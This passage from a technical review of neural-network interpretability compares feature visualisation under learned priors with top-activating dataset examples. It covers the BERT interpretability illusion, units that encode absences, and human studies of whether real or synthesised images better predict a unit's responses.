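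Regularised optimisation fits this scheme too. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ finds the peak of a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x)-\lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty plays the role of $p$. But the peak may look nothing like a typical sample. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve centred on medium grey. The most probable image is uniform grey, yet almost every sample is grainy. By a bound that Zhou and colleagues prove, the chance that a sample lies within half the usual distance of uniform grey is less than one in $10^{60}$.

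### Three criticisms of thresholds

Zhou and colleagues first object that a threshold mostly selects images that only just pass it. If the number of photographs halves with every extra unit of activation, half of the photographs above any threshold lie within one unit of it. Weighting them by $e^{\beta s}$ with $\beta = 0.35$ reduces that share to 29%.

They also object that a threshold is unstable. If it moves from 10 to 10.1, all the photographs between these values drop out, and the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite, however few photographs are involved. The soft version changes smoothly with $\beta$. The infinite value overstates the change, because KL divergence becomes infinite whenever the probability of any previously possible image falls to zero. Total variation distance, which they also use, is the largest difference between the probabilities that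 two distributions give to any set of images. By that measure, removing 2% of the selected photographs moves the distribution by only 0.02. Even so, if activations follow a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, their formulas imply that a small rise in the target average changes the cut-off distribution about nine times as much as the soft one.

Their last objection is that, for the same average activation, the cut-off distribution is at least as far from $p$ as the soft one, $q_\beta$. This is true almost by definition, since $q_\beta$ is the closest distribution to $p$ with that average.

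A toy experiment illustrates all three points. The "images" are points in a plane, gathered in four clusters, and the "activation" runs from 0 to 8 depending on the direction from the centre. Zhou and colleagues tuned both methods to the same average activation:

| Average activation | Method | Share just above the threshold | Distance from $p$ | Change when the target rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
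| 5 | Cut-off | 0.0103 | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Soft | 0.0101 | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | Cut-off | 0.0140 | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | Soft | 0.0104 | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | Cut-off | 0.0186 | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| 7 | Soft | 0.0083 | 0.510 | 0.019 |

The last two columns use total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The soft version does better throughout, though at the lowest target the shares near the threshold are almost equal.

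A second toy experiment, which compares dataset search, regularised optimisation and the soft method, is less persuasive. The soft method stays closest to $p$, but the regulariser in this test rewards points for being higher in the plane, which has nothing to do with where the clusters are. Optimisation was therefore bound to move away from $p$, so the result is weak evidence about the regularisers people use.

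The criticisms seem statistically right to me, but they concern how well a method represents $p$. Zhou and colleagues call closeness to $p$ "interpretability", on the reasonable ground that people understand natural images best. A distribution close to $p$ also preserves features that tend to occur together in $p$, including the correlates of a unit's cause.

### The experiments on DINOv3

To draw real images from something like $q_\beta$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which turns noise into a picture in many steps. At each step $i$ the model estimates the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$. The computer measures the unit's activation on this estimate and nudges the image in the direction that raises it:

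$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is what the diffusion model would have produced unaided, and $\zeta_i$ is a step size. This method, called EnergyDPS, only approximates $q_\beta$, because exact sampling needs a correction at each step that is generally impossible to calculate.

The researchers tested it on 100 randomly chosen features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, in a middle layer of DINOv3. They compared it with MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in an image, and DiffExplainer, which adjusts a set of numbers that stand in for words in a Stable Diffusion prompt. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated sets of four pictures from 1 to 4 on how clearly they shared a concept, without knowing which method had made them.

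| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| Image quality (QualiCLIP) | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| Image quality (NRQM) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM automatically score a picture without comparing it to an original. The human raters' written descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other two methods. The raters differed a lot in how much they preferred EnergyDPS. One gave it 3.57 on average and MACO 1.02, while another gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77.

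EnergyDPS probably produces clearer pictures, but none of these measures would show whether the shared concept causes the activation. If a feature responded only to snouts, four pictures of complete dog faces would still look good and score highly for clarity, and everyone would write "dog face".

### A snout and a face

Suppose a unit has activation 1 on any image that contains a dog's snout and 0 on every other image. Suppose also that in natural images, 95% of snouts appear with the whole dog face and 5% appear without it, perhaps in a close-up. The snout causes the activation, while the rest of the face is a correlate, because painting it out leaves the activation at 1.

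With a threshold of 0.5, dataset search keeps every image that has a snout and discards the others, so the face appears in 95% of the images it keeps.

For the soft version, let $\pi$ be the fraction of natural images that contain a snout. Among samples with a snout, the share that also show the face is

$$q_\beta(\text{face}\mid\text{snout}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi\,e^{\beta}}{0.95\,\pi\,e^{\beta} + 0.05\,\pi\,e^{\beta}} = 0.95$$

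The factor $e^\beta$ cancels, so 95% of the samples with a snout also have a face, whatever $\beta$ is. Raising $\beta$ pushes harder on the unit and makes snouts more common. If 1% of natural images contain a snout, the proportion of samples with one is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 60% at $\beta = 5$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 10$.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The weight $e^{\beta s(x)}$ is the same for all images with the same activation, so at any given activation level $t$

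$$q_\beta(x \mid s(x)=t) = p(x \mid s(x)=t)$$

and the same holds for the cut-off at every level above the threshold. Both methods change how often each activation level occurs. Within a level, they reproduce the natural mixture of images, correlates included.

If each image with a snout has a 95% chance of also showing a face, nine independent samples will all show faces with probability $0.95^9$, or about 63%. A person who sees only faces will probably conclude that the unit detects dog faces. With a hundred samples, the chance that all show faces falls to about 0.6%, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one snout without a face. Showing more examples therefore helps, as long as exceptions exist and the person looks for them and doesn't dismiss them as mistakes.

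Real activations are graded, so the mixture can change with $\beta$. If extreme close-ups of snouts excite the unit most and leave no room for ears, a higher $\beta$ will produce fewer faces. Something like this may have happened with one DINOv3 feature. At low activations, EnergyDPS produced green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At high activations, the pictures consistently contained a conspicuous tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more.

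Pictures with no clear ball still activated the feature somewhat, so the court may be a weaker cause than the ball. Or a faint ball may have been enough to activate the feature, and the prior may have supplied the court. We can't tell from these samples which explanation is right. Zhou and colleagues take the case as a warning against looking only at extreme activations, which seems fair.

### Weakening the prior

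Raising $\beta$ leaves the face where it is, so we might weaken the prior instead, and sample from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{\lambda}\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. There is a precedent for this. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from a formula in which the prior and the classifier had equal weight, and found that separate weights worked better.

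In the dog example, the odds of a face are 19 to 1 under $p$ and $19^\lambda$ to 1 under the weakened prior. This calculation treats "snout with face" and "snout alone" as if each were a single image.

| $\lambda$ | Samples with a snout that show the face | Chance that nine out of nine do | Best single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% | Face |
| 0.5 | 81% | 16% | Face |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.7% | Face |
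| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | Either |

Weakening the prior clearly helps a researcher who draws samples. Even at $\lambda = 0.5$, nine pictures will usually include a snout on its own. But the simplification overstates the benefit, because vastly more noisy images than clean ones contain a snout. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, a real sampler would mostly surround the snout with noise, which would remove the face but make the picture much harder to read.

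The last column is for an optimiser that looks for the single best image. It maximises $\lambda \log p(x) + \beta s(x)$. The two images have the same activation, so only the prior separates them, and the image with the face wins by

$$\lambda\,(\log 0.95 - \log 0.05) = \lambda \log 19 \approx 2.94\,\lambda$$

This advantage is positive for every $\lambda$ above zero. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it is only 0.003, but nothing offsets it because the unit's activation doesn't depend on the face. A sampler shows the exceptions in proportion to their probability, whereas an ideal optimiser never shows them. In practice, the search may stop before a very weak preference produces a face.

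A prior can even make the optimiser include something that lowers the unit's activation. If the face lowers the activation from 1 to 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the optimiser still includes the face whenever $2.94\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, that is, when $\lambda$ is above about 0.034.

Zhou and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a second goal of matching a written description of a great white shark, as scored by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. In four samples the match score went from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed greatly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A goal of resembling a particular reference photograph had a similar effect. They conclude that an outside goal can determine so much of the image that it no longer explains the feature.

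I think the same objection applies to their prior. With $f(x)$ for the match score and $\eta$ for its weight, the samples come from

$$q(x) \propto \exp\left(\log p(x) + \beta s(x) + \eta f(x)\right)$$

The prior enters this formula in exactly the same way as the shark. Both terms can decide anything that the unit leaves open.

They partly accept this. When they replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of human faces, QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479 and NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that an explanation has to be "understood relative to the chosen prior". They don't report how often human faces appeared in the pictures for features unrelated to faces, which would have directly measured how much the prior contributes.

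### The same problem in feature attribution

Researchers who study attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, have argued about a very similar problem. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a model with two inputs that ignores the second one:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. Suppose both are 1. The output is then 1, which is 1/2 above its average, and this 1/2 is divided between the inputs. Under Shapley values, a common method from game theory, each input's share is the average change it makes when the inputs are revealed in every possible order.

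To do this, we need to decide what to assume about an input that we haven't revealed yet. One option is to infer it from the revealed inputs, using the correlations in the data. If we learn first that $x_2 = 1$, we know that $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1 and $x_2$ gets credit for the rise. If we learn $x_2$ second, the expected output doesn't change. Averaged over the two orders, $x_2$ gets 1/4, which is half of the total credit, even though the function ignores it. The other option is to set $x_2$ to 1 and let $x_1$ vary as it usually does, regardless of $x_2$. The expected output then stays at 1/2, and $x_2$ correctly gets no credit.

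The second option feeds the model pairs such as $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, which never occur in the data. This intervention gives the right answer because it breaks the correlation. For the dog unit, the equivalent is a face without a snout.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a more practical example. If a model uses only body mass index, an attribution that follows the data distribution still credits body weight, because a person's weight helps predict their index.

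Janzing and colleagues also discuss SHAP, a popular software package for calculating Shapley values. In theory, SHAP was meant to stay with the data, but that was hard to compute, so the package used the second option as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, but if Janzing and colleagues are right, they were making it worse. Synthesised images may have a similar history, because each advance in realism brings a method closer to the natural distribution but may make the pictures worse at showing only what the unit responds to.

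### Strength is not the whole story

A regulariser can favour only the correlations it encodes, so strong regularisation does not always bring in correlates. Under total variation, a face around the snout adds edges and increases the penalty, so raising the penalty's weight makes the face less likely. The smoothness penalties and random shifts that *SALVE* uses can blur or simplify a snout, but they do not favour adding ears and eyes around it.

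MACO is a stronger constraint by ordinary standards, since it fixes half of the numbers that describe an image. But the only correlation Fel and colleagues build into it is how much fine and coarse detail tend to occur together in photographs.

At the other extreme, a prior with a tiny weight can still encode a great deal. In one version of the method in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the explicit prior has a weight of only $10^{-5}$, but the generator still limits which images the search can produce.

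*Feature Visualization* describes an intermediate case, a prior by Wei and colleagues that compares patches of the synthesised image with similar patches from training photographs. This prior could presumably add fur next to a snout, because both fit in one patch, but it would not directly favour adding an ear outside that patch.

To find out whether a property in a picture could have come from the regulariser, a researcher should check whether the regulariser contains any information about that property. This is easy to check for total variation but hard for a generator, because nobody has a list of the correlations a generator has learned.

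One qualification to the rule is that a penalty that uses a trained network may bring in objects even if its formula includes none. *Feature Visualization* also uses a term that makes several images for the same unit differ from one another, and warns that this can cause unrelated things such as eyes to appear. The term contains no direct information about photographs, but it measures difference with the network's own channels, which were learned from photographs. Anything that changes those channels can help to satisfy the term.

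### When the cause and the correlate never separate

The dog example assumed that 5% of snouts appear alone. If none did, $p$ would give a lone snout a probability of zero, and so would $p^\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ above zero. Neither weakening the prior nor drawing more samples would then produce one. No faithful sample of the data can separate two properties that always occur together in it, however we choose or weight the images.

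Real generators aren't perfectly faithful, which can be an advantage. When Nguyen and colleagues used their generator to excite the units for "gazelle" and "brambling" together, they got a small bird with a gazelle's horns, which can't have come from a photograph. A generator can break natural correlations if a unit's gradient pushes it to do so, but the snout unit's gradient doesn't push it to remove the face. To find out whether the face matters, a researcher has to change it and measure the activation again.

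### What the prior is good for

The same paper contains some evidence that generators don't always add the usual surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images for the "swimming trunks" unit of a classifier at many points during its training. Early images showed people against a blue ocean, but by about 300,000 training steps they had gradually changed to show the garment itself. The generator stayed the same, so it wasn't adding an ocean to every picture of swimming trunks, and the change must have come from the classifier. This is one unit, judged by eye, but keeping the generator fixed while the classifier changes can separate their influences.

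A prior can also be worth keeping even if it brings in correlates. If the snout unit also responds to a fine checkerboard, the snout and the checkerboard are both causes, but only the snout is likely to matter when people use the classifier on photographs. *Feature Visualization* makes this point by describing weakly regularised images as "less connected to real use". Zhou and colleagues add that DINOv3 is a model of natural images, so natural images are a sensible place to look for what its features represent. They concede that their prior may miss unnatural inputs that matter to the model.

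*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the choice in attribution as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". Breaking correlations is right for explaining the model, while keeping them is right for studying relationships in the data. "Dog face" correctly describes the photographs in which the dog unit is active, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description of what activates the unit.

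How much the mistake matters depends on which images the classifier is used on next. If they resemble the ones that trained the prior, 95% of snouts will still have faces and the label will mostly work. But if a veterinary clinic uses the classifier on close-ups in which only 40% of snouts come with a whole face, the label will miss most of the images that activate the unit. A prior trained on the clinic's own pictures would have made the mistake obvious, because the chance of nine faces in nine samples would have been about 0.03%.

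## What do the top-activating dataset examples leave out?

Dataset examples are real images, so a generator can't have added details such as grass. But they are limited to what the dataset contains, and researchers usually look at only the few with the highest activations. Both limits can hide what causes a unit to activate.

### One neuron, several meanings

In the best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of the language model BERT, which produces 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran four collections of text through BERT and sorted each collection separately by activation: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia and 198,085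 sentences from online novels.

The top sentences for neuron 221 had an obvious theme in each of three datasets, but the themes were unrelated. Among the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only those would have labelled it a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

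To find out how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences, each set from a single collection, and asked whether the sentences in a set shared a pattern. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the ten that most activated a random direction, which is a mixture of all the neurons with random weights. The remaining sets were drawn at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

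| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four collections, people found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. This average probably comes from only six or seven neurons, since the 25 sets cover all four collections, but it fits what happened with neuron 221.

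The second row seems to me the more worrying result. There was no particular reason for training to give random directions a meaning, yet their top sentences shared a pattern as often as neurons' did. A pattern in a neuron's ten top sentences is therefore very weak evidence that BERT uses the neuron to detect that pattern. The problem may be somewhat smaller in image networks, since *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often look interpretable, but less often than single units.

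### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that each dataset covers a small part of the language. A simple linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset most sentences came from, so the four datasets occupy different regions of activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore bound to differ between datasets.

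The second reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. If a question about a song lies furthest along some direction, other questions about songs lie close to it and are also far along. The top ten may therefore share a theme only because they are neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the similarities between a top sentence and its nearest neighbours with the similarities between the top sentences themselves. The two sets overlapped more for directions in which people had seen a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are tiny on a scale that runs to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion this explains.

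The third reason is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

The paper distinguishes local, dataset-level and global concepts to describe what a direction might encode. If mathematics is a local concept, sentences about it form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them. If it is a dataset-level concept, moving in one direction leads to more sentences about mathematics, but only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is a global concept, the same direction does so from any starting point. Only a global concept would justify labelling a neuron "mathematics" without mentioning the dataset.

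Global concepts seem to exist in BERT, but they are uncommon. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions as the activation of neuron 275 increased. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, though that is still many times more than we would expect if the collections were unrelated. The words with the most trends were mostly common ones like "can", "is" and "she", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences.

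A few unusual sentences also take up much of the lists. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions most unlike the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing the most unusual 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

### Searching more than one dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Interpretations of neurons in image networks can also depend on the dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used Network Dissection, a standard method that compares a neuron's strongest activations with hand-drawn outlines of objects and picks the object that overlaps best. They did this once with the dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal,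 and 60 of the 123 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Such neurons don't usually seem to respond to both things. When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well the label from one dataset fitted the neuron in the other, the overlap was usually below the method's own threshold for a match. Some of the labels are also poor to begin with. The overlap for neuron 239 was only 0.069 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses, where 1 would be perfect. Dogs also appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a search of ADE20k can easily miss a neuron's response to dogs.

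Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset similar to the one the network was trained on. Like a learned prior, such a dataset preserves the correlations in the training data, so a researcher looking for causes should add datasets in which those correlations are different. If a label changes between datasets, something is wrong with it. A stable label is encouraging, but it could still name a correlate that accompanies the cause in every dataset.

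Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, searched 10,000 prompts from The Pile, a large collection of books, code, academic papers and other text. They argue that their work may avoid the BERT illusion, partly because of this variety and partly because they chose neurons that help to predict one particular word, such as "as". The top prompts they used for each explanation came from at least two parts of The Pile, and usually from three to five. They add that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

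The BERT results suggest that this is a real danger. For 62% of the pairs of collections that Bolukbasi and colleagues compared, the activations of the two top tens did not overlap. If we merged two such collections, the whole top ten would come from one of them. Searching each collection separately is therefore safer.

### Below the top of the range

The few inputs that activate a unit most also account for a very small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for every channel of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They set one channel's activation to zero and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and confidence in the right answer changed on each image. They then calculated the share of the channel's total effect that came from the images that activated it most.

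| Images with the highest activations | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 accounts for about nine times as much of the channel's effect as an average image, so the top 15 are a reasonable place to start. But more than 99% of the effect occurs on other images. That share may be slightly overstated, because the total counts every small change in either direction, and some of those changes may be close to noise.

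This omission matters because neurons often respond to different things at lower activations than at high ones. In one layer near the end of ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe these as two distinct roles. Some of the dogs might be huskies photographed in snow, though, and the snow could be causing part of the activation. Comparing dogs on snow with dogs on grass would be a good check. Neuron 140 in the same layer responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels.

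La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's activations into several ranges and find a separate label for each. They found that changing the threshold for a "high" activation changed the label. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes a similar approach to language models, where a neuron's activations for each concept tend to form a bell curve with its own average. Activations in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, and people predict a unit's response less accurately there than at the extremes.

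Low activations are also useful for testing a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a unit that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we check labels against only the dogs and the cat, which activate the unit, "animal" fits as well as "pet". The other three images show that "animal" is wrong, because they are animals that don't activate the unit. Many studies ask people only whether a label matches the top images, so they can't detect a label that is too broad. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can also be too broad, since the features may fail to respond to many inputs that fit them.

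### A bias that the top images hid

In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) give an example in which the important information is in the middle of the activation range. They trained a small network to distinguish squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so the network could use position to identify the shape. Other measurements showed that it had partly learned to do so.

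The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and they were not especially likely to be on the left. Of six random images with a score close to zero, where the network is unsure, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The shapes on the left that weren't squares make the bias fairly easy to guess.

A simplified unit shows why the middle is informative. Suppose the activation rises by 2 if the shape is a square and by 1 if it is on the left:

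| Activation | Image |
|---|---|
| 3 | Square on the left |
| 2 | Square elsewhere |
| 1 | Another shape on the left |
| 0 | Another shape elsewhere |

The top-activating images contain both causes, so we can't separate them. Images with middling activations often contain one cause without the other, which helps us tell them apart. (The real network was more complicated, since the effect of position wasn't visible in the top images at all. Perhaps position mattered less once the shape was obvious.) Looking at middling images helps only with properties that affect the activation, so it wouldn't help with the snout unit, whose activation doesn't depend on the rest of the dog's face.

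O'Mahony and colleagues used the idea to repair two biased classifiers. One had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 1% of the training images. The researchers selected images with scores near zero, removed those that seemed mislabelled, and grouped the rest by their activations in the layer before the output. One group had hair between brown and blond, and another had problems such as poor lighting. The third group, which revealed the bias, consisted of blond people with short hair or masculine features. The researchers then retrained only the final layer on a balanced selection of images.

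The other classifier had to tell water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. The worst-group accuracy below is the classifier's accuracy on the combination it handles worst, such as blond men.

| Accuracy | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 47.8% | 95.4% | 68.4% | 98.1% |
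| GEORGE (groups all images) | 53.7% | 94.6% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Retrained on mid-range images | 85.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 97.3% |

The improvement for the worst group is large, though mean accuracy on CelebA fell by 4.5 points. The comparison with GEORGE, an earlier method that groups all the images, suggests that choosing the middle of the range helped. O'Mahony and colleagues say that blond men were too rare among all the images to form their own group.

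The researchers didn't try the same procedure on the top images, which would have tested the main claim more directly. A person also had to look at the groups and decide which one revealed a bias, and the biases in these two datasets are well known. The researchers tested only output units and left units inside the network to future work.

### Cats, foxes and cars

The choice of examples matters even more for a polysemantic unit, such as unit 55 of InceptionV1, the cat and car unit from *Zoom In*. *Feature Visualization* optimised several images to activate this unit while differing from one another, and they showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* doesn't list foxes, so even a careful description of such a unit can miss something.

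The top dataset examples can also miss whole categories of images that strongly activate a unit. Suppose that cats can raise a unit's activation to 10, foxes to 9 and cars only to 7. If the dataset has at least nine cat images that raise the activation above 9, all nine top images will be cats. Adding a million photographs of cars won't change that, because the list shows only the highest activations, not a representative sample of the high ones. Nine images drawn at random from all those above 6 would probably include some cars.

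Such units are common in language models too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

### When something must be missing

Some causes can't appear among the top examples, however many we show. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. The concept is then a cause of the activation, but the inputs that activate the unit most strongly don't contain it.

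In one experiment, a tiny network learned to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. The "no green" output had a positive connection to a channel that detected red and blue, and a negative connection to a channel that detected green. The image patches that activated this output most showed only red and blue, so a person would naturally call it a detector of red and blue pixels and overlook green. Feature visualisation by maximising the activation has the same problem, because the optimisation excludes anything that lowers the activation.

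Hesse and colleagues tested real classifiers by taking the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the output and pasting a small patch into one corner. For ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with one of the channel's least activating patches. For VGG19, an older classifier, the averages were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer.

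These counts are less dramatic than they sound, because the patches that lowered each channel most came from a search of a whole dataset, and almost any unit with some negative weights will have such patches. A more interesting question is whether absences affect the classifier's decisions. Pasting eight suppressing patches around the border of an image changed ResNet-50's answer 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch of another dog can also add evidence for that dog. When the patches could only lower activations, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. So absences do affect the classifier's decisions, though much less than the first comparison suggests.

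Inputs that suppress a channel seem to help with fine distinctions. For example, parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed one channel that was important for recognising Border Collies. This evidence comes from only a few channels, and the researchers picked three of eight patches for each picture to make the theme clearer.

Top examples can also hide a classifier's reliance on something being absent. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then used a standard correction, which penalises the classifier for relying on the patch when it recognises a benign lesion. When they put patches beside malignant lesions, the corrected classifier recognised just 17% of them, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as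 well raised the figure to only 43%. An auditor looking at the top images for "malignant" would have seen lesions without patches and had no reason to find them odd.

Hesse and colleagues propose two ways to find such causes. The first is to find the images with the lowest activations, or to synthesise an image that minimises the activation. The researcher has to record the activation before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because afterwards an input that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect. The second is to take images from other classes and calculate which parts of them lower the unit's activation. For example, a photograph of a spaniel can show that the spaniel's snout suppresses the Irish setter unit, which a photograph of a setter can't. These calculations are noisy, so pasting the suspected part into a strongly activating image is a useful check.

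Researchers who study animals have also begun to compare the examples that activate a neuron most with those that activate it least. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a language model to compare captions of the 15 images that most activated a neuron in a monkey's visual system with captions of the 15 that least activated it, and to suggest what distinguished them.

### In defence of dataset examples

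Most of these failures come from looking only at the top of one list, which dataset search doesn't require. *Feature Visualization* argues for synthesis but concedes that dataset examples have a big advantage in diversity, because a researcher can look "across a whole spectrum of activations". Optimisation generally gives one extremely positive example and perhaps one extremely negative one. A dataset also contains things a researcher wouldn't have thought to try, such as the spoon that looked like dog fur.

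A better display would therefore include random images from several ranges of activation, in more than one dataset, and images that fit the proposed label but don't activate the unit. Much of this takes almost no extra computation, since the activations have already been calculated. Checking a label by hand across the whole range is more expensive, because most concepts are rare and a random sample may contain no examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having people check one label against a whole dataset would cost about $600. They reduced the cost of a study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters mainly the images that matter most for the result and allowing for the raters' mistakes.

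A varied dataset can separate some causes from correlates without editing the images. La Rosa and colleagues mention the problem of deciding whether a unit recognises planes or only planes in the sky. The sky isn't necessary if photographs of planes in hangars activate the unit just as strongly, and it isn't enough by itself if photographs of empty skies leave the unit inactive.

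## Do real or synthesised images help people more to predict a neuron's response?

Real examples can leave out a cause, and synthesised ones can add a correlate. Several groups have tested which kind is more useful in practice by showing people a unit's images and asking how the unit will respond to new photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

In 2020, Borowski and colleagues ran what seem to be the first such experiments on units inside a network, using channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, the query images. Out of 50,000 photographs, one was among those that activated the unit most and the other among those that activated it least. The participant also saw up to nine reference images that strongly activated the unit and, in most trials, others that activated it as little as possible. They picked the query that seemed to belong with the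 strongly activating references, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

The queries were always real photographs, and the references were either real photographs or images synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization*. The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all of whom knew about convolutional networks. The second covered 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of whom lacked this knowledge.

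| Reference images | Experiment | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | First | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | Second | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest | Second | 73% | 65% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points. Participants who saw no references did little better than chance, so the synthesised images clearly helped. But the photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were highly confident far more often.

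The score for synthesised images fell by ten points between the two experiments, although the display was the same. The channels and most of the other conditions had changed, so the exact size of the gap between photographs and synthesised images doesn't mean much. The direction of the gap is more reliable, since photographs scored higher in all four displays compared in the second experiment.

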